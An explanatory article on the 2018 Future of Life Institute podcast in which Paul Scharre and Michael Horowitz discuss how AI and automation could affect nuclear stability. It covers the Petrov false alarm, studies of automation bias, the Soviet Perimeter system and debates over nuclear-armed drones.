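# Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on AI and Nuclear Stability: The 2018 Future of Life Institute Podcast

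## The 2018 conversation and the ideas behind it

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, the American defence scholars Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz discuss how automation and artificial intelligence might change the risk of nuclear war. The institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, released the episode on 27 September 2018, a day after the 35th anniversary of a false alarm in a Soviet missile-warning centre. The host, Ariel Conn, opened with the story of Stanislav Petrov, the officer who dismissed that alarm, and asked whether anyone could trust an automated system to decide as well as he had.

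Scharre, a former Army Ranger, had worked on weapons policy at the Pentagon, where he led the group that drafted its directive on autonomous weapons. In 2018 he ran the technology programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and had just published *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons. He is now CNAS's executive vice president, according to its staff page, *Paul Scharre*. At the time of the podcast, Horowitz was a professor of political science at the University of Pennsylvania and associate director of Perry World House, its institute for global affairs. According to DefenseScoop, he became the first director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office in 2022 and a deputy assistant secretary of defense in July 2023, and left in August 2024. He has since returned to Perry World House as its director, according to the institute's page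 *Michael C. Horowitz*.

The two were already writing a paper on the same subject with Alexander Velez-Green, a defence analyst. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) thank the Stanley Foundation for a workshop on an early draft in January 2018, eight months before the episode came out. The paper was published in December 2019. Scharre told a journalist that they wanted to understand how automation might stabilise relations between nuclear powers as well as destabilise them, Field (2019) reported in *As the US, China, and Russia build new nuclear weapons systems*.

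Conn remarked at the end of the episode that they had never defined what AI on nuclear weapons would look like, but the paper does. It mostly uses "automated" and "autonomous" to describe software that follows if-then rules written by people, like the software that flies airliners and has been used in nuclear operations for decades. The paper argues that machine learning was too immature for nuclear work, partly because an adversary could fool a neural network with doctored inputs or corrupt its training data. It predicts that cautious bureaucracies would adopt machine learning late.

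### Nuclear stability

Scharre explained nuclear stability through the problem that gave rise to the idea. In the 1950s, American strategists noticed that their bombers in Europe, parked on open runways, could not survive a Soviet surprise attack. In a crisis, American commanders would feel pressed to launch the bombers before they lost them. Soviet leaders could foresee this, which gave them a reason to attack while the bombers were still on the ground. The Americans could foresee that in turn, which gave them even more reason to launch early. This could start a war even if neither side wanted one. Scharre compared it to gunslingers who each reach for a gun because the other might, and credited the point to the economist Thomas Schelling.

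Nuclear stability means that no nuclear-armed state feels this pressure to strike first, so war starts only if someone deliberately chooses it. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A country with missiles on hidden submarines has time to check an alarm and telephone the other side, while a country whose whole arsenal sits on a few runways could lose it by waiting. When both sides have a secure second strike, neither can gain by going first. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in the 1950s that the same prospect of mutual destruction also gives both sides a strong reason to prevent accidents.

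Accidents remain possible, and Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two ways a state can escalate without meaning to. In accidental escalation, the state does something it did not intend, for example because a part fails or it loses control of a unit. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose but does not know that it is crossing an adversary's red line.

Efforts to prevent the first kind run into what the political scientist Scott Sagan called the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when leaders order their use, and must never go off by accident or without authority. Sagan thought it was effectively impossible to meet both demands. An extra lock or a second approval makes an unauthorised launch harder, but it can also fail when the order is genuine. That weakens deterrence, because an enemy who doubts that the weapons will work has less reason to hold back.

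### The Petrov incident

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre south of Moscow that controlled the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, software and staff that detect and report a possible missile attack. The satellite part, called Oko, had entered service only in December 1982, before it was fully ready. Petrov knew this better than most because he was a software engineer who spent most of his time tuning its programs, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

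The satellites watched for the infrared light of rocket exhaust. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) suggest that one of them, Cosmos 1382, probably detected sunlight reflected by high clouds over Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The satellite was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up, and the base's missile fields lay on a straight line between it and the sun. They offer this as a guess, but it fits a Soviet commission's reported finding that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting.

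Petrov heard a siren and saw a red screen with the word "launch", and the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest", as he recalled in BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). The system then reported four more launches, and the alert changed to "missile strike". The sensor had detected a flash of light, and Horowitz and colleagues think that a display reading "flash" would have been safer, although the operator would then have had to interpret it under pressure.

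The crew found no fault in the equipment or the software, but a visual check of the satellite's picture did not confirm any missiles. Petrov also had reasons to doubt the alert that no one had programmed into the computer. A surprise attack seemed unlikely to him, even in a tense year. He thought an American first strike would be overwhelming, so five missiles made no sense. The system was new, and he expected faults in it. He was even suspicious of how cleanly the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks. None of this was proof, and he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When 23 minutes had passed without an explosion, he knew he had been right. His superiors reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook.

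Conn told roughly the popular version of the story, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces and one of the three people who proposed the cloud theory, thinks the danger has been exaggerated. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, points out that the computer apparently sent the alarm automatically up the chain of command as far as the General Staff, so the decision never rested with Petrov alone. At least three higher command centres would have assessed it. More important, the Soviet Union had considered launch on warning, which means launching when an attack is detected and before any warhead lands, and had rejected it in favour of riding out an attack and then retaliating. In response to an alarm alone, the leadership would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which opens the channels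 through which a launch order can travel, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig calls a catastrophic outcome "extremely unlikely".

Podvig's evidence has gaps, which he admits. Almost no Soviet documents on accidents exist, so historians work from memoirs and interviews. Procedures show what leaders planned to do, but frightened leaders do not always follow them, and Podvig grants that the system technically allowed a launch on warning. In an earlier essay for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), he praised Petrov's decision and wrote that nobody knows what would have happened had Petrov confirmed the alarm. Still, the argument from posture is strong, and other incidents support it. In January 1978, a radar commander ran a training programme without telling headquarters, and a simulated Chinese attack reached the General Staff as a real one. The army command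 centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody had begun the retaliation procedure.

If Podvig is right, the Soviet Union's patient posture protected the world in 1983 more than one officer's instinct did. This is only limited reassurance, because other states may not be as patient. Podvig describes the American system as built for launch on warning. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed nuclear use in response to reliable data showing a missile launch, though he doubts that Russian practice has changed much.

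### How to read the near misses

The United States also had false alarms in 1979 and 1980, when computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, reported Soviet missile attacks that did not exist. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* traces the errors to computer tests and worn-out chips, and describes how bomber and missile crews went on alert in response.

Scharre told Conn that some people look at this history and see a civilisation playing Russian roulette, while others see a system that has worked every time. Scholars have argued both sides. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* (2014) concluded that the world had been lucky, and that individuals had several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and found that, with rare exceptions, the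 people in charge had been prudent and the incidents had not been very close calls. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) argued that past near misses show that failure is likely, perhaps soon.

Scharre thought there were too few cases to support a confident forecast, and simple arithmetic supports him. If each of Tertrais's 12 technical incidents had the same, independent chance of ending in a launch, then 12 incidents without one would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a chance of anything from zero to about 22 per cent per incident. That range covers both a safe system and a very dangerous one. The incidents also differed from one another. Scharre stressed how little anyone knows about how people would respond to a false alarm during a crisis as heated as that over Cuba in 1962, and Petrov's reasoning relied on the absence of such a crisis. Asked about modernisation late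 in the conversation, Scharre still offered a judgement of the record, which he found "pretty terrifying" and suspected owed a lot to luck.

### Automation by 2018

Scharre began by noting that nuclear operations used automation long before the recent advances in AI, as the Petrov story also shows. Radars and satellites already used software to pick out objects of interest, label them and pass them to operators. Stealth bombers needed automation to stay in the air, although people controlled the release of weapons. Ballistic missiles steered themselves once launched.

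Computers also helped to carry orders. Horowitz and colleagues describe an American network, in service from 1968, that sent coded emergency messages to nuclear forces. A person had to start it, but it could then deliver the message even if an attack destroyed the command centres. The Soviet Union had an automated broadcast network for battle orders and, as part of a system called Perimeter, rockets that could beam launch codes down to missile silos.

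Missile retargeting shows how the always/never dilemma can arise within a single piece of software. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. Both could reportedly restore the wartime targets in about 10 seconds, which must have made the agreement easier to accept. But according to the same reports, Russian missiles would return to those targets automatically if launched without a flight plan. An accidental launch would then send a warhead to an American target, whereas a missile with no stored target might do far less harm.

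Horowitz thought nuclear forces were already among the most automated parts of any military, because states had long used automation and redundancy to make their threats of retaliation credible. Scharre said that in 2018 people still made every decision about using nuclear weapons, but relied on information that machines had gathered and filtered.

Scharre found it very hard to imagine a state automating the whole decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz expected militaries to be more cautious here than anywhere else, though he added that he could be wrong. Both also saw possible benefits in automation. Scharre hoped that better systems could give leaders more accurate information about an adversary's forces and better control of their own. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, President Kennedy's advisers worried that Moscow would read stray American military moves as deliberate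 signals. Horowitz added that faster processing could give leaders more time to think. The later paper lists further possible benefits, such as communications networks that repair themselves under attack, but describes many of them as speculative.

It was unclear whether states would build such things. Both guests thought the nuclear powers were renewing their arsenals mainly because the equipment was old. Horowitz said that components designed to last 30 years had been in use for 60, and that most of the people who built them had died. Scharre saw a chance to redesign the whole architecture to reduce false alarms and accidents. He feared that governments would spend the money on gaining an edge over rivals and making sure the weapons always worked when ordered, and give too little thought to making sure they were never used by accident or without authorization.

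Much of the conversation concerned three questions that later evidence can help answer. The first is whether human operators would catch a machine's mistake. Scharre was deeply worried that people would over-trust a warning system that was wrong. The second is which states would automate, and whether a norm could stop them. Horowitz expected the weaker nuclear powers to find automation most tempting, and he doubted Scharre's hope for an international norm against putting nuclear weapons on drones. The third is whether the greater danger lies outside nuclear systems. Horowitz saw the biggest risk in conventional wars fought at machine speed, and Scharre mentioned deepfakes released in a crisis.

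## Would human operators catch a machine's mistake?

In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Scharre worried most about tools that gather and interpret information for people who still make every decision. As these tools become more complex, their users understand them less and find it harder to tell a sound output from a faulty one. If such a tool raises a false alarm, the officer on duty may believe it. Scharre called this a huge risk, partly because nobody might see it coming. Officials would consider the matter closed because humans were in the loop, meaning that a person had to approve any action, even though someone already deferring to the machine would approve whatever it showed.

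Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a 2026 Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Horowitz gave the example of people treating an algorithm as right 95 per cent of the time when it is right 80 per cent of the time. He expects the temptation to over-rely on algorithms to grow as they improve, because people are less inclined to check one that is right nine times out of ten than one that is no better than a coin flip.

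Horowitz shared the worry in 2018. He thought that a nuclear accident involving AI would probably begin with a state automating part of its warning process and operators trusting the algorithm too much. In his view, the outcome depended on how a military trained its operators and what procedures they followed after a warning, so the same software could be safe in one organisation and dangerous in another. It is hard to train officers to keep doubting a system that has been right for years without making them so doubtful that they ignore a real attack. The opposite of trusting a machine too much, refusing to rely on one that performs better than people believe, is called the trust gap.

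Both men still saw a case for using some of this technology, because it might reduce false alarms and give leaders better information. An algorithm can also shorten the time staff spend working out what they are looking at, which might give leaders more time to check an alarm.

### How far to believe an alarm

Invented figures can illustrate the effect of fewer false alarms. Suppose a real attack has a one-in-a-million chance on any given day, the warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks, and false alarms occur on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Over 100 million days, the system would detect 99 of 100 real attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. About 1 per cent of alarms would therefore be real.

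If *p* is the chance of an attack on a given day and *f* is the chance of a false alarm on a day without one, the chance that an alarm is real is 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

| Chance of attack that day (invented) | False alarms (invented) | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | about 1 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 100,000 | about 9 per cent |
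| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 day in 1,000,000 | about 50 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 (crisis) | 1 day in 10,000 | about 91 per cent |

Cutting false alarms a hundredfold would be a great improvement, since one would occur only about every 2,700 years, but it would also make each alarm harder to dismiss. An officer who rejected every alarm would be right 99 per cent of the time with the original system, but only half the time with the improved one.

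The crisis row is the most troubling. The system is no worse than before, but the political situation has changed, so an officer could no longer reason, as Petrov could, that a surprise attack was unlikely. An officer who did the arithmetic perfectly would believe the alarm, and would be wrong roughly one time in eleven. That mistake is not automation bias, because the officer trusts the system only as much as it deserves, so training people to be less credulous would not prevent it.

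A second, independent source of evidence would help more. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a ground radar detects 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly reports missiles 1 per cent of the time. If the radar shows nothing, the chance that the crisis alarm is real falls from 91 per cent to about 9 per cent. Spare minutes help by leaving time for such a check. The check is much less useful if both sensors feed the same faulty software.

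### Evidence of over-trust

The best-known laboratory evidence comes from flight-simulation experiments that the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Some participants had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and others had none. Those without the aid did better on a monitoring task, according to the passage quoted by Horowitz (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Those with the aid made errors of omission, missing events that it failed to flag, and errors of commission, following its wrong advice even against their training and other fully reliable indicators.

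Soldiers have made the same kind of mistake with live missiles. Early in the Iraq War in 2003, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The operators had the final say over firing, but they believed automated signals that were wrong. Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by a standing practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The case supports Scharre, because having a human in the loop did not stop the error, but it also supports Horowitz, because an army can change its culture, and Patriot crews now train on scenarios like these.

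A Soviet case is closer to nuclear decisions. The KGB developed a computer program called VRYAN to track the balance of forces with the United States and alert Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first. Horowitz and colleagues, drawing on a declassified American review, explain that intelligence officers tended to submit data that matched the leaders' existing fears. The program's assessments reinforced those fears, which peaked in 1983. An operator could not have caught this error by rejecting a single alarm, because the error was in the data. Horowitz and colleagues also suggest that many Soviet leaders trusted the numbers because they had trained as engineers, but this is conjecture.

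Cases like these cannot show how common over-trust is. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person judged whether ten partly hidden aircraft were friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, which the survey attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most.

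Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. The curve is consistent with that conclusion, but changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. A supplementary analysis comes closer to measuring mistakes. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of changes that improved the answer rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI grew.

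In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets training as officers at West Point, the US Army's academy. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compares the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds, and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. For rounds with wrong advice alone, a statistical model that adjusts for skill at the task and other differences gives 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

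Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of rounds. These figures probably include everyone who had already given the right answer, because the study counted advice as followed only if a person switched to it. Otherwise, since only about half of the AI's advice was correct, people would have rejected roughly nine out of ten correct suggestions. People do reject correct advice, though, and the result can be deadly. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

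The main result still favours Horowitz's view, since people with military training and more knowledge of AI followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. It does not prove that training made the difference, because West Point selects its cadets and the public took the survey three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission.

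The result is less reassuring for a nuclear warning centre for two other reasons. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6 per cent). That label had no bearing on whether the advice was right, though Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of good calibration, and any system in a warning centre would presumably carry the same label. Ten rounds also cannot build the trust that operators develop in a machine over years of good service. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

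### What the screen should show

One remedy is to have the display show only what the machine measured, such as "flash", which Horowitz and colleagues would have preferred to "launch" on Petrov's screen. The operator would then still have to ask what had caused the flash. But a real attack would also appear as "flash", and a frightened person with a few minutes to interpret it could dismiss an attack or believe a false alarm.

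Reliability ratings, such as the "highest" that Petrov saw, can also mislead, because they describe the signal and give little information about the chance of war. In the first invented example, the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, yet 99 per cent of its alarms are false. A display could show the chance of a real attack only if someone first entered how likely an attack was that day, and nobody knows that.

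### The 2025 debate

Scharre returned to the subject in January 2025, in a public debate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), he argued against the motion that the United States should rely more on AI to enhance decision-making in nuclear command and control, the system through which leaders receive warnings and send or withhold launch orders. Sarah Mineiro, a CSIS associate who had worked at the Pentagon, argued for it.

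Mineiro would allow AI almost everywhere in the system, but would not let it authorise the release of a weapon. She said it was already used in the design of computer chips and in the software that analyses missile-warning signals. An intercontinental missile leaves about 25 to 30 minutes for a response. If machines could identify a launch and work out its flight path faster, people would have more of that time to think. AI could also improve war games and planning.

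Scharre replied that the technology was unreliable and that a human in the loop would not make up for this, as the Patriot shootdowns had shown. His strongest argument was that a system might work well in peacetime and earn its users' trust, then fail in the first real crisis because the crisis resembled nothing in its training data. Adversaries could also tamper with it, as the 2019 paper had warned. He argued that the time gained from an earlier warning helps only if leaders know whether to believe the warning, which otherwise adds to the confusion of a crisis. In her rebuttal, Mineiro conceded the risk of biased training data and said that she wanted a tool for sorting vast amounts of data, and that nothing should replace human judgement.

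Asked how to counter automation bias under time pressure, Mineiro said that she had no easy answer and that the problem needed more study. She also admitted that after a failure it would not always be possible to trace who was responsible for the information behind a decision. Chris Andrews of the National Defense University suggested to Scharre that the record of human error was a reason to want help from machines. Scharre had given an example of such error from 2007, when the US Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours and flew them across the country without noticing. He agreed that simple automated checks could help, but said that self-driving cars had improved by driving on real roads and having accidents there, which would be too dangerous a way to improve nuclear command and control.

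By the end, both speakers wanted machines to do the tasks they do best, but disagreed about which tasks those were. Scharre sounded much harsher than in 2018, when he talked about using AI to make nuclear systems safer. This is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, because the debate format required him to oppose the motion. Mineiro said at the outset that her own position was "probably a little exaggerated for the purposes of debate".

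### Novelty and missing data

Scharre told the CSIS audience that AI systems are "terrible at adapting to novelty", which no longer holds as a general claim. AI systems now prove theorems that no one had proved before, so the proofs cannot have come from their training data. A current language model could also reproduce much of Petrov's reasoning, including that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles. In 2018 Scharre had said that machines could not yet use judgement and context as people do, and that he had no idea whether this was 5 or 50 years away. That gap has since narrowed a great deal.

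His other point, that nobody has data on a real nuclear attack, still holds, but how much it matters depends on the task. Detecting a launch requires recognising heat and motion, and countries fire test missiles and space rockets often enough to supply real examples. Horowitz told the Texas National Security Review that a launch is a relatively discrete thing to train an algorithm to look for.

Predicting an attack before any missile is launched is much harder. Horowitz and colleagues note that no one has data on which signs would reliably precede one. A country preparing to strike first may also look just like one preparing to respond to a strike it fears. In the debate, Scharre similarly accepted software that finds mobile missile launchers in images but rejected a system that would predict a surprise attack.

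Horowitz adds that people have no experience of nuclear attack either, and that human operators train on the same simulated data. He would therefore compare the AI's performance with that of whatever did the job before it. That is the right comparison, but it is very hard to make because the events are so rare. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system raises false alarms on fewer than one day in 100,000 would take about 300,000 days without a false alarm, which is more than 800 years. Simulations are faster, but they test only the situations their designers thought of.

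Success in mathematics is a poor guide here, because a warning officer has only minutes to check a machine's output, while a mathematician can take as long as needed to check a proof. Horowitz also points out that a general chatbot trained on the internet would not help anyone spot a Russian launch faster. That would take a purpose-built system with its own data, and the achievements of general models are weak evidence of how such a system would fail.

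### From over-trust to calibration

In his 2026 article, Horowitz describes over-trust as the first of three stages in the life of a technology. At first, people are more enthusiastic about the technology than its performance justifies, and they trust it too much. Disappointments and accidents then make them wary, and they still distrust it after it has improved, which creates a trust gap. His example is the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. In the last stage, calibration, knowledge and experience lead people to trust the technology as much as its performance warrants.

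Horowitz considers the first stage the most dangerous for nuclear stability, because militaries might rely too heavily on algorithms for early warning. The second stage, the trust gap, is also dangerous, since officers might ignore a tool that would have exposed a false alarm. But he suggests that a small trust gap could help guard against automation bias in missile warning. His main remedy is still education and training.

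He calls the model notional and says that there is no empirical evidence yet to settle how AI will affect nuclear stability. His research with Kahn supports the model only in part. They compared people with different levels of knowledge at one moment rather than following anyone over time. The people who knew least were wary of AI, whereas the model begins with over-trust. Horowitz and Kahn had sketched a similar life cycle in their 2023 paper, but it ended in stable overconfidence, which would be a much worse outcome for a warning centre.

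Operators also need feedback to learn how much to trust a system. Pilots and drivers use their automated systems every day and have many chances to see them fail. But a warning officer may serve for years without a serious alarm, and that record can't show whether the system is excellent or has never faced a real test. The system may also be replaced before anyone has learned its faults.

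## Which states would automate, and could a norm stop them?

Training and feedback matter only after a government has decided how much to automate. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Horowitz argued that this choice depends largely on how safe the government believes its nuclear weapons are.

A government with a secure second strike has little reason to risk automation, since it could retaliate even if its warning system missed an attack. A government that expects to lose most of its weapons, or its leaders, in the first half-hour of a war has much more to gain from speed, from aircraft or vessels that can stay on patrol longer than any crew, and from an arrangement that still works if no leader survives to give the order. Software might provide all of these, but with more accidents. Horowitz therefore expected the weaker of two nuclear rivals to be more inclined to automate, other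 things being equal.

The same automated system could look reckless to one government and sensible to another. Suppose one state puts its chance of being able to retaliate after a surprise attack at 95 per cent, and another puts its own at 40 per cent. A system that made retaliation certain would add 5 percentage points for the first state and 60 for the second. If the risk of an accidental launch is the same for both, the second state gains twelve times as much for the same risk.

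Horowitz and colleagues saw signs of this reasoning in China. American officials worry most about false alarms. According to research by Lora Saalman that the 2019 paper cites, Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack, because their early warning was weak and American weapons were getting faster. China was investing in AI tools for military decisions partly to compensate for these disadvantages.

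### Perimeter

Perimeter, a Soviet dead hand system, is the closest thing to a real test of the thesis. It was designed to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack had killed the national leadership or cut it off. Horowitz and colleagues reconstruct it from interviews with former Soviet officers and from press accounts, which differ in the details. The leadership would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. If its sensors for light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure then detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, the system would check its communications with the General Staff. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, launch authority would pass to duty officers in an underground bunker. They would decide whether to fire the rockets that carried launch codes to the missile silos.

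A false alarm like Petrov's could not have set this off, because no warhead had exploded. An accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow that also cut communications might have done so. A few officers with good reason to think their leaders were dead would then have made the final decision.

The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter, so the system could not deter an American attack. Scharre said in 2018 that it existed to influence Soviet leaders. A leader with an ambiguous warning could wait, confident that Perimeter would ensure retaliation if the attack was real, when he might otherwise have felt forced to launch at once for fear of dying before giving the order. Scharre said Americans who learned of the system after the Cold War were aghast, but that it made "an incredible amount of strategic sense" from the Soviet side. His explanation also fits Podvig's account, in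 which the Soviet Union planned to ride out an attack before retaliating. If this explanation is right, the most notorious example of nuclear automation made a hasty launch less likely. But it comes from former Soviet officers, who had some reason to present their work as prudent.

Former officials also disagree about whether the system ever entered service. In interviews in the early 1990s, Andrian Danilevich and Viktor Surikov said that the Soviet Union had investigated a dead hand, and perhaps developed one, but never deployed it. Vitalii Kataev and Varfolomei Korobushin described an active system but did not make clear how much of it was automatic. Horowitz and colleagues point out that these accounts may be compatible, because Danilevich and Surikov may have meant a fully automatic version with no officers in the bunker.

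Perimeter supports Horowitz's thesis only if a state can be "weaker" without having a smaller arsenal, because the Soviet and American arsenals were roughly equal. Soviet leaders feared decapitation, an attack that would kill them before they could respond. American leaders had a similar fear but relied on people rather than automation. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Horowitz note that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in various circumstances, a practice called pre-delegation. An insecure state can therefore delegate to officers or to machines, and its insecurity alone does not explain which it will choose.

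### Autocrats and their officers

In his 2026 article, Horowitz suggests that autocrats may favour automation because they distrust their own armed forces. Officers who control powerful weapons could turn them on the regime or refuse an order to use them. With remotely operated or automated forces, a few loyalists at a central post could do the work of many soldiers. The 2019 paper had already raised the possibility that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. Pre-delegation is about the worst option for such a leader, because it gives nuclear authority to the people the leader fears.

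The argument works better for a bomber that loyalists fly from a bunker, which gives an autocrat more control, than for a computer that can launch on its own. Such a computer takes control away, and Horowitz himself notes that leaders dislike limiting their own options in matters of escalation. Perimeter mostly avoided this problem because it was meant to act only if the leaders were dead or out of contact, and even then officers had to take the last step.

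The two explanations will also be hard to tell apart, because Russia, China and North Korea are all autocracies that have had reasons to worry about whether their forces or their leaders would survive an American attack. An insecure democracy or a very secure autocracy would be a better test. Horowitz calls the link with second-strike confidence an empirical question that the coming years should help to answer.

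### Nuclear weapons on drones

The clearest disagreement in the 2018 conversation was about drones. Scharre said he would love to see an international norm against arming them with nuclear weapons, though he thought the United States was very unlikely to do so. In 2016 General Robin Rand, the head of the Air Force's Global Strike Command, had said that the new B-21 bomber would have a crew and that he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. Scharre wanted Washington to formally state its position against nuclear-armed drones, perhaps in a speech by the secretary of defense, to send a signal to other countries.

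A government can send a nuclear-armed drone on patrol, decide later whether to use the weapon, and bring the aircraft home if it doesn't. A ballistic missile also has no crew, but it makes only one trip, and people launch it after they have decided to strike. While the drone is on patrol, control of the weapon depends on a communications link and the software on board. Horowitz and colleagues describe several ways to lose that control. The link can fail, and a program that tells the aircraft to fly home may fail too. In 2011, for example, an American RQ-170 stealth drone crashed in Iran, which gained sensitive technology from it. Hackers could also take over a drone, and there would be nobody on board to disable it. Cutting the link would shut out some hackers, but it would also prevent the government from recalling the aircraft. In the worst case, a third party could seize the drone and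 use it to start a war between two other countries.

Uncrewed aircraft are attractive because they can stay in the air longer than crewed ones. Crews have flown the B-2 bomber for at most about 40 hours at a stretch, while uncrewed aircraft had flown for 80 hours by 2019 and could stay up longer with refuelling. A state that expected to lose its airfields in a first strike could keep part of its force in the air.

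Horowitz doubted that a norm would hold. He agreed that nuclear-armed drones were a bad idea, but said they were the worst idea for the United States, which did not need them. He thought that if North Korea, India or China decided that drones would make it more secure than missile silos an enemy could destroy, other countries would struggle to dissuade it. Scharre replied that states differ in how much they care about looking responsible. He said North Korea would not care, but India might, because it wants to be seen as a great power. Horowitz agreed that this was a fair point.

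By 2026 Horowitz was counting on self-interest to provide much of the restraint that a norm would. He writes that most countries are unlikely to build uncrewed nuclear systems if they think doing so would weaken their control over them. He makes an exception for Russia and admits that it is a large one.

Russia is developing Poseidon, earlier called Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that carries a nuclear warhead. President Putin confirmed in March 2018 that it existed and described it as an answer to American missile defences. In October 2025 he announced that Russia had tested it with its reactor running. Russian leaders feared that missile defences and precision weapons together could neutralise their deterrent, a motive that fits Horowitz's thesis well.

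Poseidon is weaker evidence that Russia has let a machine make decisions. A Russian source suggested that the torpedo might use AI to evade enemy forces, but the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expects it to follow simple, reliable and fairly direct routes. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it could choose its own target. They also thought it would add little to Russia's deterrent, because a torpedo cannot reach inland targets.

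Whether Poseidon would break Scharre's proposed norm depends on how Russia uses it. If a submarine releases it on a one-way trip to a port, it works like a slow missile, though the trip to New York would take more than a day and a half, and the two sides might agree to stop fighting in that time. If it waits off a foreign coast for years, as Horowitz says it could in theory, it is on patrol and has all the problems of a nuclear-armed drone. Negotiators would have to write a rule that covers the second use, which inspectors would find hard to distinguish from the first.

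Scharre thought the number of countries that would have to agree was a further obstacle. During the Cold War, two governments could settle most matters between them. With six or ten, one state outside a treaty can give a member a reason to leave or cheat. The United States withdrew from its missile-defence treaty with Russia because it wanted protection against North Korea and Iran. Russia built missiles that violated the treaty on intermediate-range forces while China, which had never signed, was building missiles of its own. Scharre also recalled the naval treaties of the 1920s, which collapsed after Japan defected. Horowitz described the nuclear powers as a chain, in which China worries about the American arsenal, India about China's and Pakistan about India's. A ban on nuclear drones would therefore have to be acceptable to Pakistan as well as to the United States and Russia.

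### Automation as a threat

A state could also announce its system to the world rather than keep it secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. Strategists often compare nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can win, because only the other driver can still avoid the crash. In the podcast interview *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), Keating, a journalist, imagines President Kennedy telling Moscow in 1962 that his ships would automatically fire on any vessel that crossed the blockade of Cuba, and that he could not stop them. Nuclear threats against another nuclear power are usually hard to believe, because carrying them out would be suicidal. Automation could make them more believable, because a computer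 would carry them out regardless.

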